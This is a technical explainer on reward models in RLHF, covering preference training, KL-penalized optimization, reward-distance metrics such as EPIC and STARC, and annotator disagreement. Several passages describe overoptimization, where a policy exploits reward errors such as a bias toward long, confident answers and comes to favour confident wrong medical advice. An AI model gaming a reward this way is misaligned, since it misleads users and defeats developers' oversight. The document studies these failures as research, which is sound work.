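# What it means for a reward model to be misaligned

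## What is a reward model, and where can it go wrong?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, called the score, meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train the language models behind chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, or to filter their answers. The language model that produces the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries different behaviours and training makes the better-rewarded ones more frequent. When the scores are based on human judgements, this training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

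At this stage the policy learns only from the scores, so errors in the scores can become errors in the policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates the question of whether the reward model matches what the user intends from the question of whether the policy does. A policy can fall short even with a perfect reward model, for instance because training stalled or the policy never tried the good answers. It can also score very well under a reward model whose scores are wrong, in which case the fault is in the reward model.

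### Why developers train a scorer

For some tasks, a written rule is enough. A program can run code against tests, or compare the result of a calculation with a known solution. Such checkers give a clear pass or fail, but *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that they need a known answer or an exact specification. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even in mathematics and coding, a developer may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness.

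Most requests have no such check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer could write a formula over the robot's sensor readings that roughly captures a clean table, but the robot might then maximize the formula and leave the table dirty. Text has the same problem. ROUGE, a common automatic measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) calls it a rough proxy for quality. A summary that drops the word "not" can keep nearly all of the overlap and state the opposite of the truth.

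People can often recognize a good answer that they could neither write themselves nor define with a formula. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer can take as much knowledge as giving it.

People can't score every answer directly, because reinforcement learning involves far more attempts than anyone could look at. Christiano and colleagues therefore fit a function to a limited number of human judgements and used it to score the other attempts.

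### From preference pairs to scores

Developers usually start with a language model, the starting policy, that they have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. They sample two answers to the same prompt from it, or from several models, and ask a labeler which is better. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up a preference pair. Labelers compare answers instead of scoring them because comparing is often easier. Two people may agree that one summary is better than another but disagree about whether it deserves a six or an eight.

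The scorer is usually a language model too. Developers take a copy of the starting policy and add a small layer that outputs one number for the whole text. What remains is to turn "this one is better" into numbers, and for that most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

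P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training then adjusts the scorer so that the labels become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

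loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the scorer gives A a 2 and B a 1. The margin is 1, and the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is σ(1) = 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeler picked A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the labeler picked B. In the second case, training shrinks the margin and eventually reverses it. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 for either choice.

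If we add 5 to both scores, A has 7 and B has 6. The margin is still 1, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, more generally, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shift their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data average zero. Similarly, a 7 for a recipe and a 2 for a poem do not make the recipe the better answer, because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt.

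Stretching the scores does change the prediction. If A has 4 and B has 2, the order is the same as before, but the predicted preference for A rises from 73% to 88%. The size of the margin determines how often people are predicted to choose one answer over the other, and that prediction can be wrong even when the order is right. The plain formula also lets the prediction get arbitrarily close to certainty. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic because people make mistakes even in clear cases, so they assumed that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, a margin of 1 gives a prediction of 71% instead of 73%, and no margin gives more than 95%.

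### From scores to behaviour

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy unchanged, whereas in a related method, rejection sampling, developers then fine-tune the policy on the top-scoring answers. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether the top answer leads by 0.01 or by 10.

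Reinforcement learning does change the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often one called proximal policy optimization, shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that training maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

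KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

This trade-off has an exact solution. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the starting policy gives answer y to prompt x. The best possible policy is

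π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through the derivation line by line, and the idea is short. The KL divergence is itself an average, of log(π/π₀) over the policy's answers, so it fits under the same average as the score. Rearranged, the whole objective becomes −β times the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side above, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions are equal, so the optimum is the point where they coincide.

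When two answers are compared, Z(x) cancels, and the trained policy's odds of writing one rather than the other are the starting policy's odds times exp(margin/β). Suppose the starting policy was equally likely to write A or B, and A scores 1 point higher. At β = 1 the odds become e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so when the policy writes one of the two, it writes A 73% of the time. At β = 0.5 the odds are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the share rises to 88%. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every score. Unlike best-of-n, this kind of training depends on the size of the margins as well as the ranking of the answers.

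The same formula shows how a rare mistake can become a common one. Suppose the starting policy writes a bad answer once for every thousand times it writes a good one, and the reward model wrongly scores the bad answer 5 points higher. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad answer relative to the good one by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so it writes the bad answer about 22 times as often as the good one. Real training only approximates this optimum. Researchers study how much damage follows in practice as part of work on overoptimization, which means training so hard against a learned reward that true quality levels off or falls.

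Rafailov and colleagues also solve the formula for the score. Any policy implies a score for each answer, β × log(π/π₀), up to a constant for each prompt. Their method, direct preference optimization, uses this implied score to fit the policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Misleading labels still distort the policy, as they would distort a reward model.

### Judges, rubrics and single steps

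The scorer described so far returns a number without reasons. A generative judge is a language model that receives written instructions and writes an assessment ending in a mark or verdict, from which a program extracts the reward. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), such judges typically work from implicit criteria, whereas a rubric scorer works from an explicit list. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five artefacts for a museum exhibition, with requirements such as exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period, and each with its historical significance. The judge checks the answer against each item, and a formula combines the results into one number. Process reward models score the individual steps of a piece of reasoning, and can in principle locate the line where a proof breaks. *A Survey of Process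 Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with models that judge only the final answer. Developers still have to decide what a good step is. As Liu and colleagues explain, some train the model to judge whether a step is correct in itself, while others train it to estimate how likely the step is to lead to the right result. A correct but useless step can score well by the first standard and badly by the second.

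All of these can fail in much the same ways as the scalar scorer, although the cause may be a judge's instructions or a missing rubric item rather than preference labels.

### One pair of answers, five faults

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant whether antibiotics will cure a cold. In answer A, the assistant explains in two sentences that they won't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. In answer B, it confidently fills a page, recommending a course of amoxicillin and giving a dosage. Only A is correct, so the developer wants the reward model to score it clearly higher.

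A reward model can lose information about disagreement among labelers. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers choose answer A because it is correct, while 40 choose B because they put more weight on detailed guidance. A model that gives each answer a single score can reproduce the 60–40 split, but its scores can't distinguish two groups with different priorities from 100 people who all found the choice hard. A model that treats the majority's choice as everyone's loses the split as well.

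Distribution shift is a difference between a reward model's training data and the data it has to score. If the preference pairs came from cooking and travel questions, they didn't teach the reward model to tell sound medical advice from unsound, and its scores for A and B may be little better than random. Reinforcement learning can also cause distribution shift, even when the subject stays the same, because the policy starts to write answers unlike any in the training pairs.

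A spurious feature is a property that correlates with quality in the data but doesn't make an answer better. In many preference pairs, the longer and more confident answer may have been the better one. A reward model that has learned to favor length and confidence instead of accuracy will score B higher, even though labelers who knew the facts would have chosen A.

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still be miscalibrated. Suppose 95 of 100 labelers prefer response A to response B, but the reward model scores A only 0.1 higher, which amounts to predicting that 52% would prefer A. Best-of-n would still pick A. But reinforcement learning at β = 1, starting from a policy that writes A and B equally often, would produce a policy that still writes B almost half the time.

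The remaining fault is that the reward model can be trained on the wrong target. Labelers without medical training may pick B because it sounds expert, and since the question is essentially yes-or-no, they can't judge the answer unless they already know it. A reward model that learns their choices accurately, with a low loss and well-calibrated margins, will reward bad advice. Stiennon and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of mismatch between the quality researchers had in mind and what labelers actually evaluated by training their labelers and checking their agreement with the researchers throughout the project.

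A reward model that gives B a 2 and A a 1 might do so because of distribution shift, a spurious feature or a wrong target, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. If the target is wrong, it isn't obvious that the reward model has made a mistake, because its scores match the labelers' choices even though they contradict medical fact.

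## Wrong compared with what?

The reward model scores the confident wrong answer about antibiotics (B) 2 and the correct one (A) 1, and 60 of 100 labelers again prefer A. The reward model passes if the test data contain a single label from one of the 40 who chose B, but fails if they contain the majority's choice. Compared with the full split, it is off by 33 percentage points, since a margin of 1 in B's favor predicts that 27% of people would choose A. A pharmacist would call it wrong, while a larger reward model with the same bias toward long answers would also score B higher.

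"Misaligned" describes a relation between a reward model and a reference reward, so a claim that a reward model is misaligned is incomplete unless it specifies the reference. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a different relation, between the reward model and the policy. The policy keeps changing during training while the reward model stays fixed, so the scores become less reliable. A reward model could keep up with its policy perfectly and still reward bad medical advice.

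### The references that studies use

The cheapest reference to collect for judging a reward model is one person's recorded judgement. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests reward models on HelpSteer, where one annotator rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. This leaves out what other people would have said. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model that always scores A higher will agree with a randomly chosen labeler only 60% of the time, and the 40% counted as errors will be disagreements between people. The record can also hide a gap between the annotators' preferences and the researchers', which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists among the difficulties of collecting data.

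A majority vote removes much of this noise, but it gives a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split the same label. Majority labels can also be impossible to satisfy all at once. Suppose three annotators rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so every reward model gets at least one comparison wrong. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong and Yu, 2026) points out that pooling annotators who differ can produce such cycles in preference data.

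Recording the full split keeps the information that a vote discards. But it takes many judgements per pair and describes only the people who gave them. It also can't show that the answer 60% of them chose is true.

For some requests, a program can check the answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also use IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. This removes labeler noise, but the program checks only the stated requirement, so an answer can respect the word limit and say nothing useful. IFEval has both a strict and a loose checker, so someone still has to decide what counts as complying.

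Games and simulators offer the most complete reference, because they return a reward for every possible move, including moves that nobody has labeled. Researchers can then calculate exactly how much worse an agent scores when it is trained on a wrong reward. This calculation doesn't show whether the built-in reward is what anyone wants. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game whose reward is a weighted sum of eight features. Somebody chose those weights, and different weights would reward a different style of landing.

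Work on language models usually compares a reward model with a larger one that substitutes for human judgment, and whose scores are often called the "gold" reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that human evaluation is too expensive and slow to supply the scores needed to track a policy throughout training. References called "gold" differ considerably in quality. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), the term means the reward that human values would induce, but the experiments have to approximate this with a simulated reward model, a language model judge, or human feedback.

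A stand-in can share the faults of the models it tests. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter stand-in, fine-tuned on preferences derived from votes on Reddit stories. The reward models under test belong to the same model family and were trained on the stand-in's labels. The paper acknowledges that part of the advantage it measures could come from preferences they share with the stand-in, rather than from agreement with people. The distance between a stand-in and what people want is usually unknown, but if it were 0.3, a reward model 0.1 away from the stand-in could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 away from what people want.

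### Differences that do no harm

Two reward functions can differ and still train the same policy, so a fair comparison has to ignore some differences. The simplest is a constant added to the reward of every response to a given prompt. It cancels in the margin between any two of those responses, so it doesn't change KL-penalized training. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves the same for a family of penalties that includes KL divergence.

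The constant does matter when answers to different prompts are compared. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of six reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of a pool of HelpSteer answers, as a developer might do to choose training data. The selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a 0-to-4 scale, against 2.83 for a random pick. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, which preserves the order within each prompt, and repeated the selection. The average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the original scores partly reflected this, even though Bradley–Terry training does not enforce it.

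In tasks with several steps, such as games, the harmless difference is called potential shaping. Give every state s of the task an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and for each step from s to the next state s′ add to the reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, the policy gains five extra points when it enters a room with potential 5 and loses them when it leaves, so going in and out gains nothing. Over a whole run that ends in a state with potential zero, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, which the policy can't influence. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that if the task is a single answer to a single prompt, only a constant for that prompt remains.

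Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a positive number keeps every ranking and is harmless if training has no KL penalty. If there is a penalty, the multiplication has the same effect as dividing its coefficient, β, by that number. Suppose two developers both use β = 0.1, but one has a reward model whose scores are three times as large as the other's. That developer is in effect training at β = 0.033, so a difference between the two policies may come from the weaker penalty rather than the quality of the rewards.

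Changing β can undo a change of scale, but not a change that widens some margins and narrows others. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues recall in *STARC* (2023) that, for choices among a fixed set of options, two rewards rank all mixtures of the options the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

### A perfect ranking with the wrong margins

Suppose four answers to one prompt have reference rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 10, and a reward model gives them 0, 1, 9 and 10. All six pairs are in the right order, so the ranking accuracy is 100%, and best-of-n picks the same answer under either reward. But the reward model scores the third answer almost as high as the best one, even though its reference reward is only 2.

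Researchers measure the cost of such a mistake as regret: the reference reward lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the reference reward. Write J(π) for the average reference reward of the answers that policy π produces. Then

regret = J(policy trained on the reference reward) − J(policy trained on the learned reward)

Without a KL penalty, both policies always write the fourth answer, and the regret is zero. With β = 1 and a starting policy that writes all four answers equally often, the optimal policy for the learned reward writes the third answer 27% of the time and the fourth 73% of the time, for an average of 7.85. The optimal policy for the reference reward almost always writes the fourth and averages nearly 10, so the regret is about 2.15 points.

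Real training may stop short of the optimum, so we can also measure the worst case, which is the furthest J can fall when training moves to a policy that does at least as well under the learned reward. Suppose one policy writes the fourth answer 90% of the time and the first answer 10% of the time, while another always writes the third. Both average 9 under the learned reward, but under the reference reward the mixed policy averages 9 and the other averages 2. The learned reward doesn't penalize moving from the mixed policy to the other, even though J falls by 7 of the 10 points available.

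### EPIC: comparing rewards without training a policy

A direct way to test a reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and that a bad result could come from either the reward or the training. A good result can mislead too. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

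Their alternative, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, compares the two rewards directly. It starts by removing potential shaping. For each step in which action a leads from state s to state s′, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the average runs over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any potential added to the first term cancels against the others, so all shaped versions of a reward come out the same. For single answers to prompts, this amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score.

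Next, EPIC takes a sample of steps, the coverage distribution, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. Correlation ignores scale as well as any overall constant. The distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for rewards that differ only in harmless ways (counting scale as harmless), about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

In the example with four answers, subtracting each reward's average gives −3.25, −2.25, −1.25 and 6.75 for the reference and −5, −4, 4 and 5 for the reward model. The correlation is 54/√(62.75 × 82), or about 0.75, and the distance is about 0.35. That is about half the distance between unrelated rewards, even though the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. But the result depends on the sample. Without the third answer, both rewards give 0, 1 and 10, and the distance is zero.

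This dependence also appears in the guarantee that Gleave and colleagues prove. If D is the distance between the two rewards, the regret of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the reference reward. K says how well the sample covers what the optimal policies do: no step may be more than K times as frequent under those policies as in the sample. If an optimized policy writes a certain kind of answer a thousand times as often as it occurs in the sample, K is at least a thousand. The bound can be very loose. In the example, K is 4 and the bound is far above the 10 points that anyone could lose, so it rules nothing out. It becomes informative only when the distance is close to zero.

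EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, so a large distance doesn't prove there will be any. Gleave and colleagues show that no reward distance could give such a bound for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same, and even a completely wrong reward causes no regret.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues get around this by fixing the environment first. Their Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics are a family of distances with the same general plan: remove harmless differences, divide by size, and measure what is left. In the version they test most, the adjusted reward for taking action a in state s is the average, over the states s′ that may follow, of

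R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

V(s) is the average total reward that a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, collects from state s onwards. Subtracting V(s) leaves how much better the action is than that policy's usual behaviour.

This adjustment removes potential shaping and also S′-redistribution, which EPIC keeps. For example, suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. One reward gives 10 points in the first room and none in the second, while another gives 5 in either. A policy's average reward is the same under both, so the difference can't affect which policy is better, but the EPIC distance between two such rewards can still be positive.

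After dividing each adjusted reward by its norm, a measure of its size, STARC takes the distance d between the results. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that d is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that if training moves from π₁ to any policy π₂ that does at least as well under the learned reward, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d

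for some constant U. Conversely, there is always some such pair of policies for which the loss is at least L × (max J − min J) × d, with another constant L above zero. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret.

The STARC paper gives two reasons why EPIC tracks regret less closely than STARC does. First, EPIC counts differences between reward functions that no policy can act on. Second, EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the reward, whereas STARC's compares it with the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. If a game pays 1,000 points whatever the player does and one more for winning, missing that one point is a negligible loss relative to 1,000, but it is the most the player could lose.

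To test this, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778. STARC reached 0.856 with the same way of measuring size and distance, and 0.873 when they summed absolute values instead of squares. With a different choice of norms, the correlation for EPIC's adjustment dropped to 0.052. They measured regret only between optimal policies, so the experiment doesn't test the worst-case bound.

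Estimating the distance in larger environments is harder. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a potential-shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimate was 1.26 for a second reward with an extra target and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original. The estimates were therefore inaccurate but ranked the three rewards in the right order.

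### What language-model researchers use instead

Both methods come from work on games and robots and need a reference reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances mainly for datasets that include a reference reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that computing STARC's value function V can take nearly as much work as training a policy, which these methods were meant to avoid. This is less of a problem for single answers, where V is just the prompt's average score.

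Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, applied STARC to language models. They trained small models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to reconstruct that reward from the models' outputs before and after training. Because they had chosen the classifier themselves, they could use it as the reference. The reconstruction that best separated the two kinds of output had an AUC of 0.922, meaning that it would score a random preferred output above a random rejected one about 92% of the time. Its STARC distance was 0.822, worse than the 0.709 of the standard method it was meant to improve on. Another variant had a slightly lower AUC, 0.909, and the smallest distance, 0.628. (The paper's text attributes the smallest distance to the first variant, but its table shows otherwise.) Their formula subtracts one average from all scores, so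 it would treat two rewards as different even if they differed only by a constant for each prompt. Like EPIC, it also ignores scale, which under a KL penalty is harmless only if the developer adjusts β.

A small distance may also matter less than it seems. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) repeatedly revised rewards for simulated robots and used EPIC to compare them with the benchmark's own reward. The policies improved, but the rewards came no closer to the benchmark's. Across tasks, the rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 in one set of environments and +0.08 in the other. This doesn't contradict EPIC's guarantee, which doesn't cover rewards that are far from the benchmark's. Many of those can evidently still train a good policy.

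When there is no reference reward, researchers can still check whether a reward model ranks outcomes as people do. Benchmarks such as RewardBench do this with answers to the same prompt. Muslimani and colleagues use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs that the reward orders as a person does minus the share it orders the other way. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of Lunar Lander's reward. Practitioners who saw the coefficient produced rewards that led to successful landings 63% of the time, compared with 20% for those who didn't, though with so few people both figures are very uncertain. Measuring order can therefore help a designer, but it would give the reward in the four-answer example a perfect score.

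### Why preference data may not settle which reward is right

More data might not reveal the mistake in that example. If labelers always pick the answer with the higher reference reward, the scores 0, 1, 2, 10 and the scores 0, 1, 9, 10 fit their choices equally well, however many pairs they judge. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward partially identifiable when several candidates would fit even unlimited data.

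People's mistakes in comparing answers can help distinguish the two rewards. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, 73% of them would prefer the third answer to the second under the reference reward, where the margin is 1, and 99.97% would under the learned reward, where it is 8. Enough repeated judgements of the same pair would therefore tell the two rewards apart, but only if the assumption about people's mistakes is correct. Suppose the chance of preferring A is σ(s × margin), where s is the sharpness of people's choices. An 88% preference can then come from a margin of 2 with s = 1 or a margin of 1 with s = 2. Bradley–Terry training avoids this problem by fixing s in advance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone don't determine the scale when a model has to learn the noise as well as the reward, and it adds labels on individual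 answers to recover the scale.

Comparisons also identify reward differences only where the data cover them, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses. If the better answer is also the longer one in every pair, a reward for quality and a reward for length fit the data equally well. More pairs of this kind would never separate the two rewards, but a few pairs in which the longer answer is worse would.

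Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues consider it harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. Whether the third answer deserves a 2 or a 9 makes no difference for best-of-n on answers like those in the data, but it does matter for KL-penalized training. Selecting answers across prompts also requires the constants, which preference pairs don't determine.

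## What should a reward model say when people disagree?

Developers usually keep only the majority's choice for each pair of responses, which treats disagreement between annotators as noise around one right answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on two datasets with every annotator's individual label.

MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000, with three to five annotators who rated each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. Annotators were divided on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They had strong preferences on both sides for 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs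 with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it did not have the sharpest disputes in their data.

### What people disagree about

The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

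| What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| What an unclear prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Declining a task as beyond the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
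| One kind of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and a reasonable person could want either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors like length, technical depth and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. The percentages are rough, since the three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

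Some labels may not express a taste worth respecting. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, and gave different answers when asked again months later. Other people make up a preference on the spot, and would have made up a different one if the question had been worded differently. In tests on two datasets of human feedback, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of annotators would reverse some close verdicts, but the paper reports that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, which random noise wouldn't do.

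Consistency checks don't detect when annotators interpret the same word differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give the same answers again next month, and their values may not conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend better instructions in this case and reserve methods for representing diverse preferences for when people's preferences really differ.

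The 60–40 split over antibiotics differs from the earlier cases because a medical fact settles the question, but in the training data it would look exactly the same as a 60–40 split over the necklaces.

### How reward models score divided pairs

To reflect disagreement at all, a reward model should give a divided pair a smaller margin than a pair on which everyone agrees. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict the annotators' combined ratings. Its average margin was 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed, 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie, and 1.22 on divided pairs, about halfway between. But the average was higher, at 1.34, on pairs with strong preferences on both sides, where the disagreement was strongest.

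The researchers also tested whether a small margin could identify a divided pair. They measured this by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random divided pair has a smaller margin than a random agreed one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two large public reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made almost no difference.

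Language models that act as judges did no better. On MultiPref, a judge with a standard prompt picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided people and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. In divided pairs where one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, it chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If a developer decided that the assistant should refuse whenever some users want it to, the assistant would get lower scores from this judge for doing so.

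As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The difference between two answers' scores then also has a distribution, which the researchers divide into regions. A difference within half a point of zero is a tie, one of up to 1.5 points is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong preference. Training matches the probability of each region to the share of annotators who gave that label. The researchers classify a pair as likely to divide people if the two means are close relative to the standard deviations.

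This raised the AUROC on MultiPref to 0.615, which is 0.16 higher than the best Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data, with equal accuracy in predicting preferences. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, also a gain of about 0.16. This is clearly better than chance, but the model still gets more than a third of such comparisons wrong.

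### Hidden context and the student-aid case

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity or instructions. In a widely used Anthropic dataset, labelers judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. A reward model trained on both has to give each response a single score, even though its input doesn't show which standard applied.

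Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Answer A leaves out the grant, and answer B explains it. Suppose that for 80% of users, A is worth 1.0 and B is worth 0.9, because the extra paragraph is a small nuisance. For the other 20%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1.0, because they can't see how to afford college without the grant. These values are called utilities.

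If all users pick the answer that is worth more to them, 80% of the labels favor A. The Bradley–Terry fit sets σ(margin) = 0.8, so

margin = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in favor of A

But the average utilities point the other way:

A: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80

B: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.92

The reward model perfectly predicts what a random user would choose. Problems arise when a developer uses its scores to measure how much good an answer does. Best-of-n will always pick A over B. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5 and a starting policy that writes both equally often, the trained policy writes A 94% of the time.

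More labels of this kind wouldn't show how strong the preferences are, but users' mistakes would give some indication. If users choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, with s = 1, the richer users can hardly tell the answers apart and pick A 52% of the time, while the poorer ones pick B 73% of the time. Overall, only 47% of the labels favor A, so the fit correctly ranks B first. Once s rises above about 5, the richer users choose A consistently enough that the fit ranks A first again.

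Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### The voting rule inside a Bradley–Terry fit

With only two answers, the fit simply follows the majority. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule:

Borda count of y = average, over the alternatives z, of P(a random labeler prefers y to z)

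Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When training has pushed the loss as low as it will go, a small change in any one score no longer reduces it. For the score of y, this means that

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The right-hand side is the Borda count, and the left-hand side is the win rate the scores predict. Raising r(y) raises the predicted win rate against every alternative, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and that each answer's score can be set independently.

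Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this ranking agrees with average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, as when labelers are merely careless. The two can differ when some answers divide people more than others.

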